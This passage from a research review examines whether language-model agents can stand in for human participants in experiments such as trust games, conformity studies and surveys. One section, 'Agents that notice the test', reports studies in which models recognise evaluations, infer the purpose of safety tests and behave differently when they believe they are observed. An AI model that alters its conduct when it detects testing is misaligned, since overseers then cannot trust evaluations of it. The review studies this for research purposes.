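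A group could be more willing than an individual to push the person for at least three reasons. It might care more about the five lives, care less about the rule against killing, or be less reluctant to act. The usual dilemma can't separate these explanations because they all lead to the same answer. If pushing the person would only save five others from bruises, however, a group more concerned about consequences would object more strongly than an individual, while a group less concerned about the rule would object less.

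Psychologists use sets of dilemmas that vary the consequences, the rule and the need to act. Marta Rokosz and colleagues used this method in a 2025 study, cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, and attributed the shift in human groups entirely to greater concern for consequences. The average across the six models looked similar, because discussion significantly raised ratings only when acting gave the best outcome and broke no rule.

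Individual models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of beneficial actions that broke a rule, and that result barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Llama 3.3 groups shifted much more clearly towards beneficial actions, but they also became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, which greater concern for consequences cannot explain. Averaging the models therefore produced a more humanlike pattern than some of them showed.

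The difference matters when a researcher uses the agents to predict the effect of a new intervention. Reminding a group of the rule against killing might restrain agents that had started to neglect it. It would have less effect on people who still respected the rule but had come to care more about the lives at stake. Discussion also gives agents more text to build on, so the shift may not depend on having a group. Having a single agent reconsider the dilemma six times would show how much of the shift comes from extra reasoning.

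### From judgement to choice

Researchers who use questionnaires ask a model for an answer even when it would not give one unprompted. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to choose from the available options. Lee and colleagues forbade refusals from the start. Both methods fill gaps in the data, but the answers may be less stable than those a model gives readily.

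Approving of an action in a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tests agents in MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which the moral choice earns the agent less. The researchers vary the moral context, the pressure to survive and the behaviour of the other agents. An agent that calls contributing to a common fund right may still keep its money once the prompt states what contributing would cost. The payoffs are not real income, so MoralSim tests how an agent weighs moral considerations against a stated goal.

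What people judge acceptable also differs from what they say they would do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people responded to 24 dilemmas. Some judged whether an action was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. Language models showed a related gap in the whistleblower scenarios.

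The study measured only two kinds of answer, and none of the 240 people had to act. The gap between what people judge acceptable and what they actually do could be larger than the gap between those answers, especially where acting is frightening or expensive. A surrogate that matches people's ratings of what is acceptable would therefore need a separate check before anyone used it to predict what people would do for a relative in danger.

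## Whether agents respond to the situation or to the known experiment

Many of the experiments researchers run on agents are famous. Economists have run thousands of trust games over thirty years, as Li and colleagues note, and many textbooks describe the seizure experiment and its results. A language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of both. An agent that sends half its money, or fails to help when others are listening, may be responding to the situation in the prompt. It may also be reproducing a published finding, behaving as it infers the experimenter wants, or following a word in its persona, such as "cooperative".

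Contamination means that a model's training data includes an experiment and its results. It matters most to researchers who want to go beyond known experiments, because a model can't recall the result of a study nobody has run. To test whether an agent is responding to the situation or to the known experiment, a researcher can name the experiment in the prompt, disguise it as an ordinary task, or keep its structure and replace its content.

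| Explanation of a human-like result | Experiment named | Experiment disguised | Content replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the situation | Little change | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Recalls a published finding | Effect remains or grows | Effect remains if the task is still recognisable | Effect shrinks or disappears |
| Acts the expected part | Effect appears or grows | Effect shrinks or disappears | Effect remains if the prompt names the experiment |
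| Follows its persona | Little change | Effect remains | Effect remains |

These tests can't distinguish an agent that follows its persona from one that responds to the situation, so the researcher also has to vary the persona. Several explanations can be true at once. Naming an experiment would affect people too, since someone who knew they were in a famous conformity study would probably resist the group. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that even an agent that responds to the situation may do so by a process quite unlike a person's.

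### Naming, disguising and rewriting classic experiments

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) combines all these changes in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments for language-model agents. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The agent has no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a disagreeable one. Bose released 41,904 trials from seven experiments, but two of the experiments did not work as tests of the human effect.

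The clearest results come from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors all give the same wrong answer. People repeat the wrong answer about 37% of the time. In the invented version, agents match strings of symbols instead of lines. The table gives the share of trials in which two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, repeated the wrong answer.

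| Model and prompt | Lines | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, disguised, no persona | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, named, no persona | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, named, agreeable | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, disguised, no persona | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, named, no persona | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, named, agreeable | 46.2% | 3.8% |

Of the two models, only gpt-oss-120B conformed to the group without a persona, and only when the prompt named the experiment. It then conformed more than twice as often as people, and in some answers it identified the correct line before giving the group's answer instead. It seems to have been playing the expected role. The word "conformity" in the prompt could also have worked as an instruction to conform, which Bose could check by giving the task the wrong name.

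Llama conformed often only when the prompt named the experiment, the persona was agreeable and the task used the familiar lines. If it had only been responding to the words "group harmony", it should have conformed about as often with symbols as with lines. Instead, its conformity fell from 46.2% with lines to 3.8% with symbols, which fits recall of the line experiment better. The fall can't easily be explained by the errors Llama models made when working alone. They made more mistakes with symbols than gpt-oss-120B did, but an agent that is less sure of its answer has more reason to follow the group.

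Bose's other results, all from gpt-oss-120B, show that using an invented scenario doesn't rule out every kind of recall. In framing experiments, people tend to choose a sure option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. The share of people choosing the sure option differs by about 50 percentage points between the two framings. For the model, the difference was 2 points in the disguised textbook version and 62 points when the prompt named the experiment. It grew to 79 points when the prompt named the experiment and used an invented scenario. The model can't have copied that figure from a paper, but it may have learned what framing experiments generally find and applied this to the new scenario.

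New content can also change which answer is sensible. In anchoring experiments, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates move about halfway towards it. The number had no effect on the model's estimates when the model could already give the true quantity. When the quantity was invented, the model almost copied the number, but it had no other information to use. A rewritten trust game could have the same problem if the new story contained less information about the agent's partner than the original.

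Naming an experiment doesn't always produce the expected result. People are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it. In the model, this sunk-cost effect never exceeded 2 points under any combination of label, content and persona. The model had presumably learned the textbook finding but didn't reproduce it. The prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper, which may have made the right choice too obvious.

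### When the answers cannot measure the effect

Bose describes three ways an experiment designed for people can fail on agents. One of them, persona dominance, is a particular risk for studies of trust. In a test of reciprocity, another agent either did the model a favour or did not, then asked for costly help. The model helped every time when given an agreeable persona and almost never when given a disagreeable one. The favour made no difference in either case, so the experiment measured only the persona. When the model had no persona, the favour made it more likely to help in one version of the test and less likely in another.

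A persona trait can also reverse an effect. The disagreeable persona, "comfortable disagreeing with others", changed the named framing effect from 62 points to −32. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues tested ten models on 45 findings about people. A general instruction to act as a participant noticeably improved agreement on 15 findings and worsened it on another 15.

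Population collapse occurs when a researcher treats repeated runs of a model as a population. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. To test a model for this tendency, Bose compared its estimates with the share of its runs that made the same choice. If 95 of 100 runs choose tea and the model estimates that 80% of people would, it appears to underestimate agreement by 15 points. But 80% may be a good estimate for people. The model seemed to underestimate agreement in every condition, by 4 to 19 points, because its runs were so alike. A trust-game study would have the same problem if researchers judged agents' expectations of repayment against what copies of the same agent returned.

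The third kind of failure, safety selection, happens when refusals remove answers unevenly. Bose asked agents to divide points between members of their own group and another group. The groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B refused in 14.4% of disguised trials and 23.8% of those that named the experiment, but with either persona it refused in at most 3.1%. When the groups were formed by a coin toss instead, naming the experiment made refusals less common, perhaps because the name showed that the task was harmless.

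Suppose that a share *m* of runs refuse and a share *p* of the rest favour their own group. Had every run answered, the share favouring its own group would lie between

(1 − *m*)*p* and (1 − *m*)*p* + *m*.

If *p* is 60%, this range is 46% to 70% when 23.8% refuse, but only 59% to 61% when 1.9% refuse. The true rates in two conditions that both show 60% could therefore differ by as much as 15 percentage points. More runs would not narrow the range, so a study has to report refusals separately for each condition. Refusals are easy to miss, and Bose's program at first classified them as formatting errors because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies.

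PsyAgentBench is a better guide to how researchers should test agents than to how agents in general behave. Only the conformity test covers more than one model. Each experiment has one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so a difference between them may come from a peculiarity of one of the stories. Bose has not yet tested prompts that give an experiment the wrong name, and a planned bystander experiment has no results.

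### Recognising an experiment without reproducing it

Contamination does not guarantee a human-like result. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 classic studies on ten models and asked two of the models to identify two of the studies. They scored each simulation from 0 to 1 by how likely the agent and human data were to support the same conclusions. The side-effect study found that people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful.

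| Model | Trust game: recognised | Trust game: score | Side-effect study: recognised | Side-effect study: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.29 | 100% | 0.998 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65% | 0.35 | 5% | 0.997 |

The models usually recognised the trust game but reproduced its human results badly. gpt-oss-120B reproduced the results of the side-effect study, though it usually did not recognise the study. This counts against the idea that agents match people only where they remember the results. But memory could still have affected the trust game, because a model may have recalled something other than the human results, such as the theoretical prediction that a selfish trustor sends nothing.

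The researchers also reworded both studies and replaced names with general descriptions. The trust-game score barely changed, from 0.352 to 0.321 with new wording and 0.345 without names. But these versions kept all the amounts and options, which make the game easy to recognise in any wording.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, looked for a link between recognition and accuracy across many more experiments. Given only the experimental materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the exact title of the source paper in 29 of 175 cases. The closeness of its guess to the real title correlated only weakly with how well its answers matched people's (r = 0.11, p = 0.18), though the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.26. A model may also know a famous finding without knowing the paper's title.

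Another way to detect reliance on familiar text is to change the meaning of a text while keeping nearly all of its wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* includes some clear examples, although Dillion and colleagues criticised its rewordings as confusing. People gave an average moral rating of −2.94 to someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave", which made the act an ordinary favour, raised the rating to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82.

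There is also some evidence that agents can go beyond known results. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents play public goods games. Changing the game's name affected contributions in the same direction as in people. The agents also showed two effects of priming (exposing players to cues such as cooperative words) that researchers had studied in other games but not in this one. However, random guessing would get both directions right one time in four, and a model that had read about priming could apply the general finding to a new game. Stronger evidence comes from work that Sreedhar and colleagues cite, in which a model predicted the results of unpublished experiments about as well as those of published ones.

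Researchers rarely check for contamination. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies tested models on new scenarios. If a model has seen the scenarios used to test it but not the ones a researcher wants to predict, its accuracy on the test will be misleadingly high.

One solution is to define every scenario of interest in advance and test people on a random selection. For example, five starting sums, four multipliers and three numbers of rounds make 60 trust games. A researcher could run 20 of them with people, using ten to choose the best prompt and the other ten to measure its error. Hullman and colleagues explain that the measured error is then a fair estimate for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the games. The estimate does not apply to games outside the set, or show why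 the model succeeds.

### Changing one fact and changing others by accident

Even an agent that has never read about an experiment can give a misleading result, because it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023, last revised 2025) shows this in a simulated shop. Gui and Toubia gave GPT-4o-mini a product and its price and asked it to supply other facts. When they raised the price, the model also supplied higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the expiry date.

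These facts may well go together in real shops. An experimenter who sets prices at random, however, changes only the price, and everything else stays the same on average. Suppose that raising the price of a drink from $5 to $6 would reduce the share of customers who buy it by 10 percentage points. If the model assumes that a rival drink has also become 80 cents dearer, and each extra dollar on the rival's price adds 8 points to sales of the first drink, the simulated reduction is only

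10 − (0.8 × 8) = 3.6 points.

The treatment effect is confounded, meaning that it mixes the effect of the price with that of something that changed alongside it. Gui and Toubia compared the model with 991 people on 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. As prices rose, people bought less, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

Researchers can state the missing facts in the prompt, but this draws attention to them. When the prompt gave a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real customers often don't check the other price. Adding personal details to the prompt also helps only up to a point. As the researchers increased the number of details from 14 to 30, the model's errors first shrank and then grew.

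Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model how the experiment works. A prompt that gives a price of $6 can be read as asking what customers do when a product happens to cost $6 or what they do when an experimenter sets the price at $6. Their prompt makes the second meaning clear by explaining that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that each customer sees only one price. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and just over 60%.

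With the explanation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Some of this improvement may have come from another change to the prompt, which asked the model to predict customers' choices as an expert instead of telling it to be a customer. An error of 0.40 is still large, and 0.53 is worse than always answering 50%, which can never be wrong by more than 0.50. Training the model on people's answers about other types of product helped much more, reducing the error to 0.13 without the explanation and 0.11 with it.

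However, this remedy gives the model more clues about the experiment. In Bose's conformity test, naming the study created the effect. A researcher can limit the risk by explaining the random assignment without naming the study or its hypothesis. But a model given the design is predicting what participants will do, and is no longer in a participant's position. This is suitable for a researcher who only wants a prediction.

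### Agents that notice the test

An agent may realise that it is in an experiment even if the prompt disguises it. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires when they had seen enough questions to infer that someone was evaluating them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often work out the precise purpose of a safety test.

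*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether the internal activity of six models differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in style, and its success doesn't show that the distinction affects what a model does.

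*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The researchers strengthened or suppressed this awareness by altering the models' internal activity. This changed how readily the models carried out tasks, but the direction depended on the model, so there is no standard correction. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) also found that agents communicated differently when told in the prompt that someone was observing them.

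Most of this work concerns safety tests. People in a laboratory also know they are in a study, but as *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) explains, experimenters usually hide its purpose from them, while a model may infer it. This is probably a bigger problem for the seizure experiment than for the trust game, whose players know they are in an economic experiment. Darley and Latané's students thought the emergency was real, and an agent that suspects a test has no reason to believe that anyone is in danger.

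Researchers can check what agents write for signs that they recognise the experiment. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, searched 1,800 explanations from OpenAI's o3 for words linked to the original human experiment. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, and the surname of Cars Hommes, a researcher behind that experiment, also appeared. The model mostly mentioned the laboratory when working out how to earn more, not when trying to copy a known result. An agent can also recognise an experiment without saying so, so the researchers asked each model what it thought the main result was.

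### Controls for the trust game and the seizure experiment

Changing the multiplier would test the trust game better than rewording it. If trustees return the usual 37% of what they receive, each dollar sent brings back 56 cents with a multiplier of 1.5 and $2.22 with a multiplier of 6. An agent that acts to earn money and predicts this return should send much less when the multiplier is 1.5, while one that has only learned that people send about half would send half in both games. People need to play these versions as well.

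Researchers should present the same game under its own name, under no name and under a false one, such as a study of gambling. If the amounts transferred change with the name while the payoffs stay the same, the agent is probably playing a role. To isolate the effect of possible repayment, the prompt could say that a coin toss decided whether the other player may return money. The agent then has no reason to imagine a kinder partner when repayment is possible than when it isn't, and human players can read the same sentence. Researchers could check whether the agent imagines the same partner by asking the model to describe the partner in each version, in separate conversations.

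Experiments should also control for personas. Xie and colleagues gave one of their trust-game agents a strong sense of justice, which might affect its choices more than the rules do. Running the same agents with only a name, and then with the opposite trait, would show whether they still behave differently in the trust and dictator games. If one persona always sends everything and another always sends nothing, the experiment has failed in the same way as Bose's reciprocity test.

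A useful control for the seizure experiment would be to keep the other listeners but tell the agent that their headphones have stopped working, so that only the agent can hear the victim. An agent that responds to the situation should then help as readily as if it were alone, while one that has learned only that larger groups help less would still help less readily. This would be a good test of the agents that Dong and colleagues designed to imagine outcomes, which helped less in larger groups.

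Group size can also change the model's other assumptions about the situation. With five listeners, it may suppose that one has medical training or has already gone for help. The prompt should specify these facts identically for every group size, although mentioning them may make the agent think about them more than a frightened student would. The emergency should be unfamiliar, such as a gas leak in a colleague's kitchen during a video call, and should interrupt another task so that the agent isn't waiting for it.

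Both experiments need several new stories, so that the result doesn't depend on the details of one. They also need new human participants for at least the disguised versions, and more participants if the stories differ much in their effects.

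## How well agents recover effects, variation and individuals

An agent may match people in one trust game only because that game happens to suit the model. Comparisons across many experiments show how often agents match people and how far off they usually are, which helps us judge whether the trust and bystander results are typical.

### Direction and size of effects

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report the most favourable result in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the respondents. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least matching human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so contamination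 does not explain the success.

A correlation stays just as high if every predicted effect is double the real one. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that this is roughly what happened. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, the effects GPT-4 predicted were on average about double the real ones. Halving every prediction would not always correct the error, because in the trust experiments of Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 overstated one human effect and understated another.

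Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 45 findings about people from 12 studies, including the original trust game. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction matched, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect, and overestimates were more common than underestimates.

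The two projects' results differ partly because they used different kinds of experiment. Hewitt and colleagues used survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions about it, which is close to what a language model does. Liu and colleagues also included strategic games, where several models did badly. On their scale of agreement from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5, told to act as a participant, scored 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in the games. GPT-5 Nano with demographic personas did better in the games (0.65) than in social psychology (0.43), so success in one area does not reliably predict success in another.

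Agents also have trouble with interactions, in which one feature of a situation changes the effect of another. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 133 findings from the *Journal of Marketing* with 19,447 personas played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). With so few interactions, the true rate could be from about 13% to 48%. Hoq and Weninger cite a larger replication in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of main effects and 46–63% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so some of the original findings may have been wrong.

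This matters for the bystander effect because an agent could easily reproduce the effect but miss that it shrinks or reverses in dangerous emergencies. None of these projects directly tests whether agents miss this exception. Yeykelis and colleagues, for instance, left out every experiment that required physical action.

The marketing study also included 24 findings where the human result was not close to significant (p above 0.1). Agents produced a significant effect in 14 of these and agreed with the human result in the other 10. Someone using agents to screen ideas for a study would therefore waste time on many that have no effect on people.

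### Variation between people

Agents' answers usually vary less than people's. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined agents from four earlier projects. In three of them, the standard deviation of the agents' answers to a typical question was between 49% and 63% of the human figure. In the fourth, where GPT-3 answered political survey questions, it was 99%. This difference may be partly because GPT-3 dates from before developers routinely trained models to be assistants.

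An effect can look larger than it is when agents' answers vary little. Researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people send $1 more in one version of a game than in another, with a standard deviation of $3.75, *d* is 0.27. If agents also send $1 more, but with a standard deviation of only $0.50, *d* is 2.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) based agents on interviews with 1,052 Americans, then put the agents and the interviewees through the same five experiments. Both groups showed a significant effect in the same four, but in three of those the agents' effect size (*d*) was between three and nine times the human one. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of effect sizes, but this falls to about 0.75 without one experiment that had a very large effect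 in both groups.

The loss of variation is a particular problem for research on social groups. Angelina Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that models used in place of participants can flatten identity groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. An agent described only as a 70-year-old woman has to rely on what its training text associates with older women. A thousand such agents will probably be more alike than a thousand real women of that age, and differences between age groups will look sharper than they are.

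An advertising experiment by Yeykelis and colleagues shows how hard it can be to identify a stereotype. People preferred whichever of two cameras a manufacturer had developed with a university, and so did agents with the same mix of ages as the human sample. But agents aged 65 to 80 and agents from the rural Deep South generally chose Camera A, whichever camera had the university's support. Agents aged 18 to 22 generally chose Camera B. The researchers suggest reasons why real people in some of these groups might respond differently. Without human data from each group, they can't tell whether the results show a limit of the original effect or only stereotypes in the model about older people and Southerners.

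Longer descriptions of people may make agents' accuracy more even across groups. The interview-based agents of Park and colleagues had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and political groups than agents given only demographic facts, though the agents within each group could still be too alike.

### Predicting a particular person

Park and colleagues also make the best-known case that agents can predict individuals. An AI interviewer spent two hours asking each participant about their life and views on social issues, and the prompt for that participant's agent contained the whole transcript. Participants then completed surveys and games, and repeated them two weeks later.

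On the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and behaviour, the agents gave the same answer as the person they represented 69% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as the people themselves did. For agents given only demographic facts, that figure was 71%.

The two-hour interviews helped predict people's opinions but not their choices in the economic games, which included both roles of the trust game. The interview-based agents' choices correlated with people's at 0.66, but their average error was no smaller than that of agents given demographic facts or a short self-description (p = 0.89).

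Even the 0.66 may be weak evidence that the agents capture individuals. Park and colleagues appear to have calculated a correlation for each person across the games and then averaged them. A model can score well on this measure without any information about the person.

| Statement | Average answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should keep promises | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Most neighbours are honest | 7 | 6 | 8 |
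| Strangers usually return lost money | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lending to strangers is safe | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A model that predicts the average answer for everyone correlates at 0.96 with Ana's answers and 0.95 with Ben's, but its predictions can't be used to tell which of them is more likely to trust a neighbour or lend money to a stranger.

Ahn and colleagues removed this advantage by subtracting each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions. The agents' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the remaining variation. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the agents, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

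Most of the variation the agents missed was stable over time. In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the averages was stable. Only a small part of this stable variation came from people who give higher or lower answers to everything. The rest was specific to the question, as when someone trusts neighbours but not banks. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific variation, while the agents recovered about 10%.

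Adding detail to the persona helped only a little. In another dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation around the averages with no persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit in Psych-201, a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling models a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores changed their predictive accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.02 (*d*).

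These findings don't contradict the gain that Park and colleagues saw on survey questions. Ahn and colleagues did not test the interview-based agents, whose advantage over demographic agents must come from something in the interviews. The average answer also can't replace an agent on a new question, because it can't be calculated until people have answered.

The results suggest why interviews helped with the survey and not with the games. The agents that Ahn and colleagues studied recovered far more individual variation on ten policy questions than on the others, probably because the personas contained related information. An interview about someone's life and politics overlaps with a survey of attitudes but reveals little about how much of $10 that person would send to a stranger.

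### Choosing and training better models

Researchers can get somewhat closer to human behaviour by using a base model, which is trained only to predict text, instead of the assistant developed from it. Binz and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the answers people gave, and the base model did better in almost every comparison. This agrees with Cheung and colleagues, who found strong omission bias only in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

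The average difference is small but growing. Its *d* is 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved with each generation.

Further training on human choices can more than make up for this loss. Centaur was trained on 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). Binz and colleagues found that this training improved predictions on tasks outside the training data, with an effect size of *d* = 0.28.

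Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies left out of training, the best model's answers were closer to the human distributions than those of the model it started from, by 36% in one version of the paper and 26% in another. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the trained model could predict differences between individuals. In unseen studies, it explained 1.8% of the variation around the averages, about the same as GPT-4o-mini without such training.

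Training can also improve one kind of match while worsening another. Training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but lowered the correlation between its average answers and people's from 0.77 to 0.59. The trained version also recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as the original.

A newer option is the decision model, which takes a description of a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In November 2026, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona) compared ten decision models with eight language models. The comparison used a household spending survey, a field experiment on job choices, and Mei and colleagues' data on people playing games, including the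 trust game.

In the job experiment, applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at various wages. The share choosing each job changed gradually with the wage gap. The four leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, while language models tended to switch all at once. In the games, the leading decision models were also closer than the language models to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the remaining one showed no significant difference.

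Language models were better than the decision models at giving the most typical human answer in the games. In some of these games, people's choices are spread so widely that choosing at random matches the distribution fairly well, so the decision models' success may come partly from spreading their probabilities. Only the four leading decision models beat random choice on this measure. The study does not test whether a decision model can predict what a particular person would do.

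### Correcting agents with a small human sample

Instead of trying to remove an agent's errors, a researcher can measure them on a small group of people and subtract them. Each person in the group plays the game, and so does an agent with that person's profile. Many more agents, with profiles from the same population, also play. The estimate is

mean of all agents' answers + mean of (human answer − agent's answer) in the paired sample.

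Suppose that 10,000 agents send $6.90 on average in a trust game. A random sample of 200 people sends $5.50 on average, while the agents paired with them send $6.80. The agents therefore send $1.30 too much, and the corrected estimate is $6.90 − $1.30 = $5.60. This is $0.10 above the human average because the paired agents send $0.10 less than agents in general, which suggests that the 200 people may be slightly less trusting than the whole population.

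The correction removes the agents' average error however large it is. Whether it makes the estimate more precise than the 200 people alone depends on how well the agents predict individuals. If σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and agent answers, and ρ is the correlation between people and their agents, the variance of the difference between a person and their agent is

σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A.

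With so many agents, the correction helps only if this is smaller than σ_H², which requires ρ to be greater than σ_A/(2σ_H). If the standard deviation among agents is half that among people, ρ has to exceed 0.25.

A weighted version multiplies the $0.10 adjustment by a factor chosen from the paired data, so that poor predictions count for less. The table shows how many people a study without agents would need for the same precision, assuming standard deviations of $3 for people and $1.50 for agents.

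| Correlation between people and their agents | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 190 people | 208 people |
| 0.6 | 308 people | 312 people |

At a correlation of 0.2, the simple correction makes the estimate slightly worse, and the weighted one improves it as much as adding eight participants to a sample of 200. GPT-4.1 with full personas comes close to this correlation, since the 4.4% of variation it explained implies 0.21. In the data of Kovacs and colleagues, each person's dictator-game choice explained 12.5% of the variation, so profiles that included it could make an estimate from 200 people as precise as one from about 229. But an ordinary regression could use that choice just as well, without any agents.

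Each version of an experiment needs its own correction for the agents' error. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 sent $0.9 more than people in the trust game and $2.7 more in the matching dictator game. Someone who subtracted the trust-game error from both results would estimate that people sent $5.4 in the dictator game, but they sent $3.6.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several estimators of this kind improve precision in experiments. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. The method still needs people to take part in the same experiment.

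### Replacing participants or adding to them

Supporters of wide use think agents can offer more than a cheap survey. In *Beyond Static Responses*, Haase and Pokutta (2025) describe six levels of simulation, from a model that classifies text to large societies of agents that learn from one another and develop norms. They argue that such societies would let researchers study social processes at a scale human experiments can't reach, though they call for careful validation.

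The missing variation could distort a simulated society more than a survey, because a few reliable cooperators or exploiters can change how everyone else behaves. Without the people who send everything or nothing in a trust game, a simulated society might settle on different norms even if its agents' average behavior matched that of people.

In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Jacy Anthis, a researcher who favours simulation, argues that one more year of focused work could improve the models substantially. Since then, base models and decision models have improved, but assistants have been moving further from human behaviour.

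Teo, who surveyed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026, rejects using agents in place of people in strategic games. He argues that neither personas nor training on human data has closed the gap between models and people, and that agents are reliable only where people play almost as standard theory predicts. The leading decision models are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because they came closer to the spread of human choices in games where people clearly depart from the theory. However, their training data may have included text about those games, so a new game would be a fairer test.

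Bickley objects more generally that a synthetic sample has no stake in the issue and no local knowledge, and that it may obscure the views of minorities. Companies can also change or withdraw a model without notice, which prevents other researchers from repeating a study. Liu and colleagues had to switch to a newer version of Grok for part of one study because its developer had retired the old one.

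Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, take a position in between, in which simulated respondents add to surveys and experiments but do not replace them. Bickley would accept much of this, since he considers agents useful for pilot studies and notes that forecasts from GPT-4 and people together were more accurate than either alone. The main disagreement is over studies with no human data. A trust game is easy to run on a few hundred people, so there is little reason to leave them out. Researchers may be more tempted to rely on agents alone when studying dangerous emergencies and serious wrongdoing, where they have the fewest human results to check the agents against.
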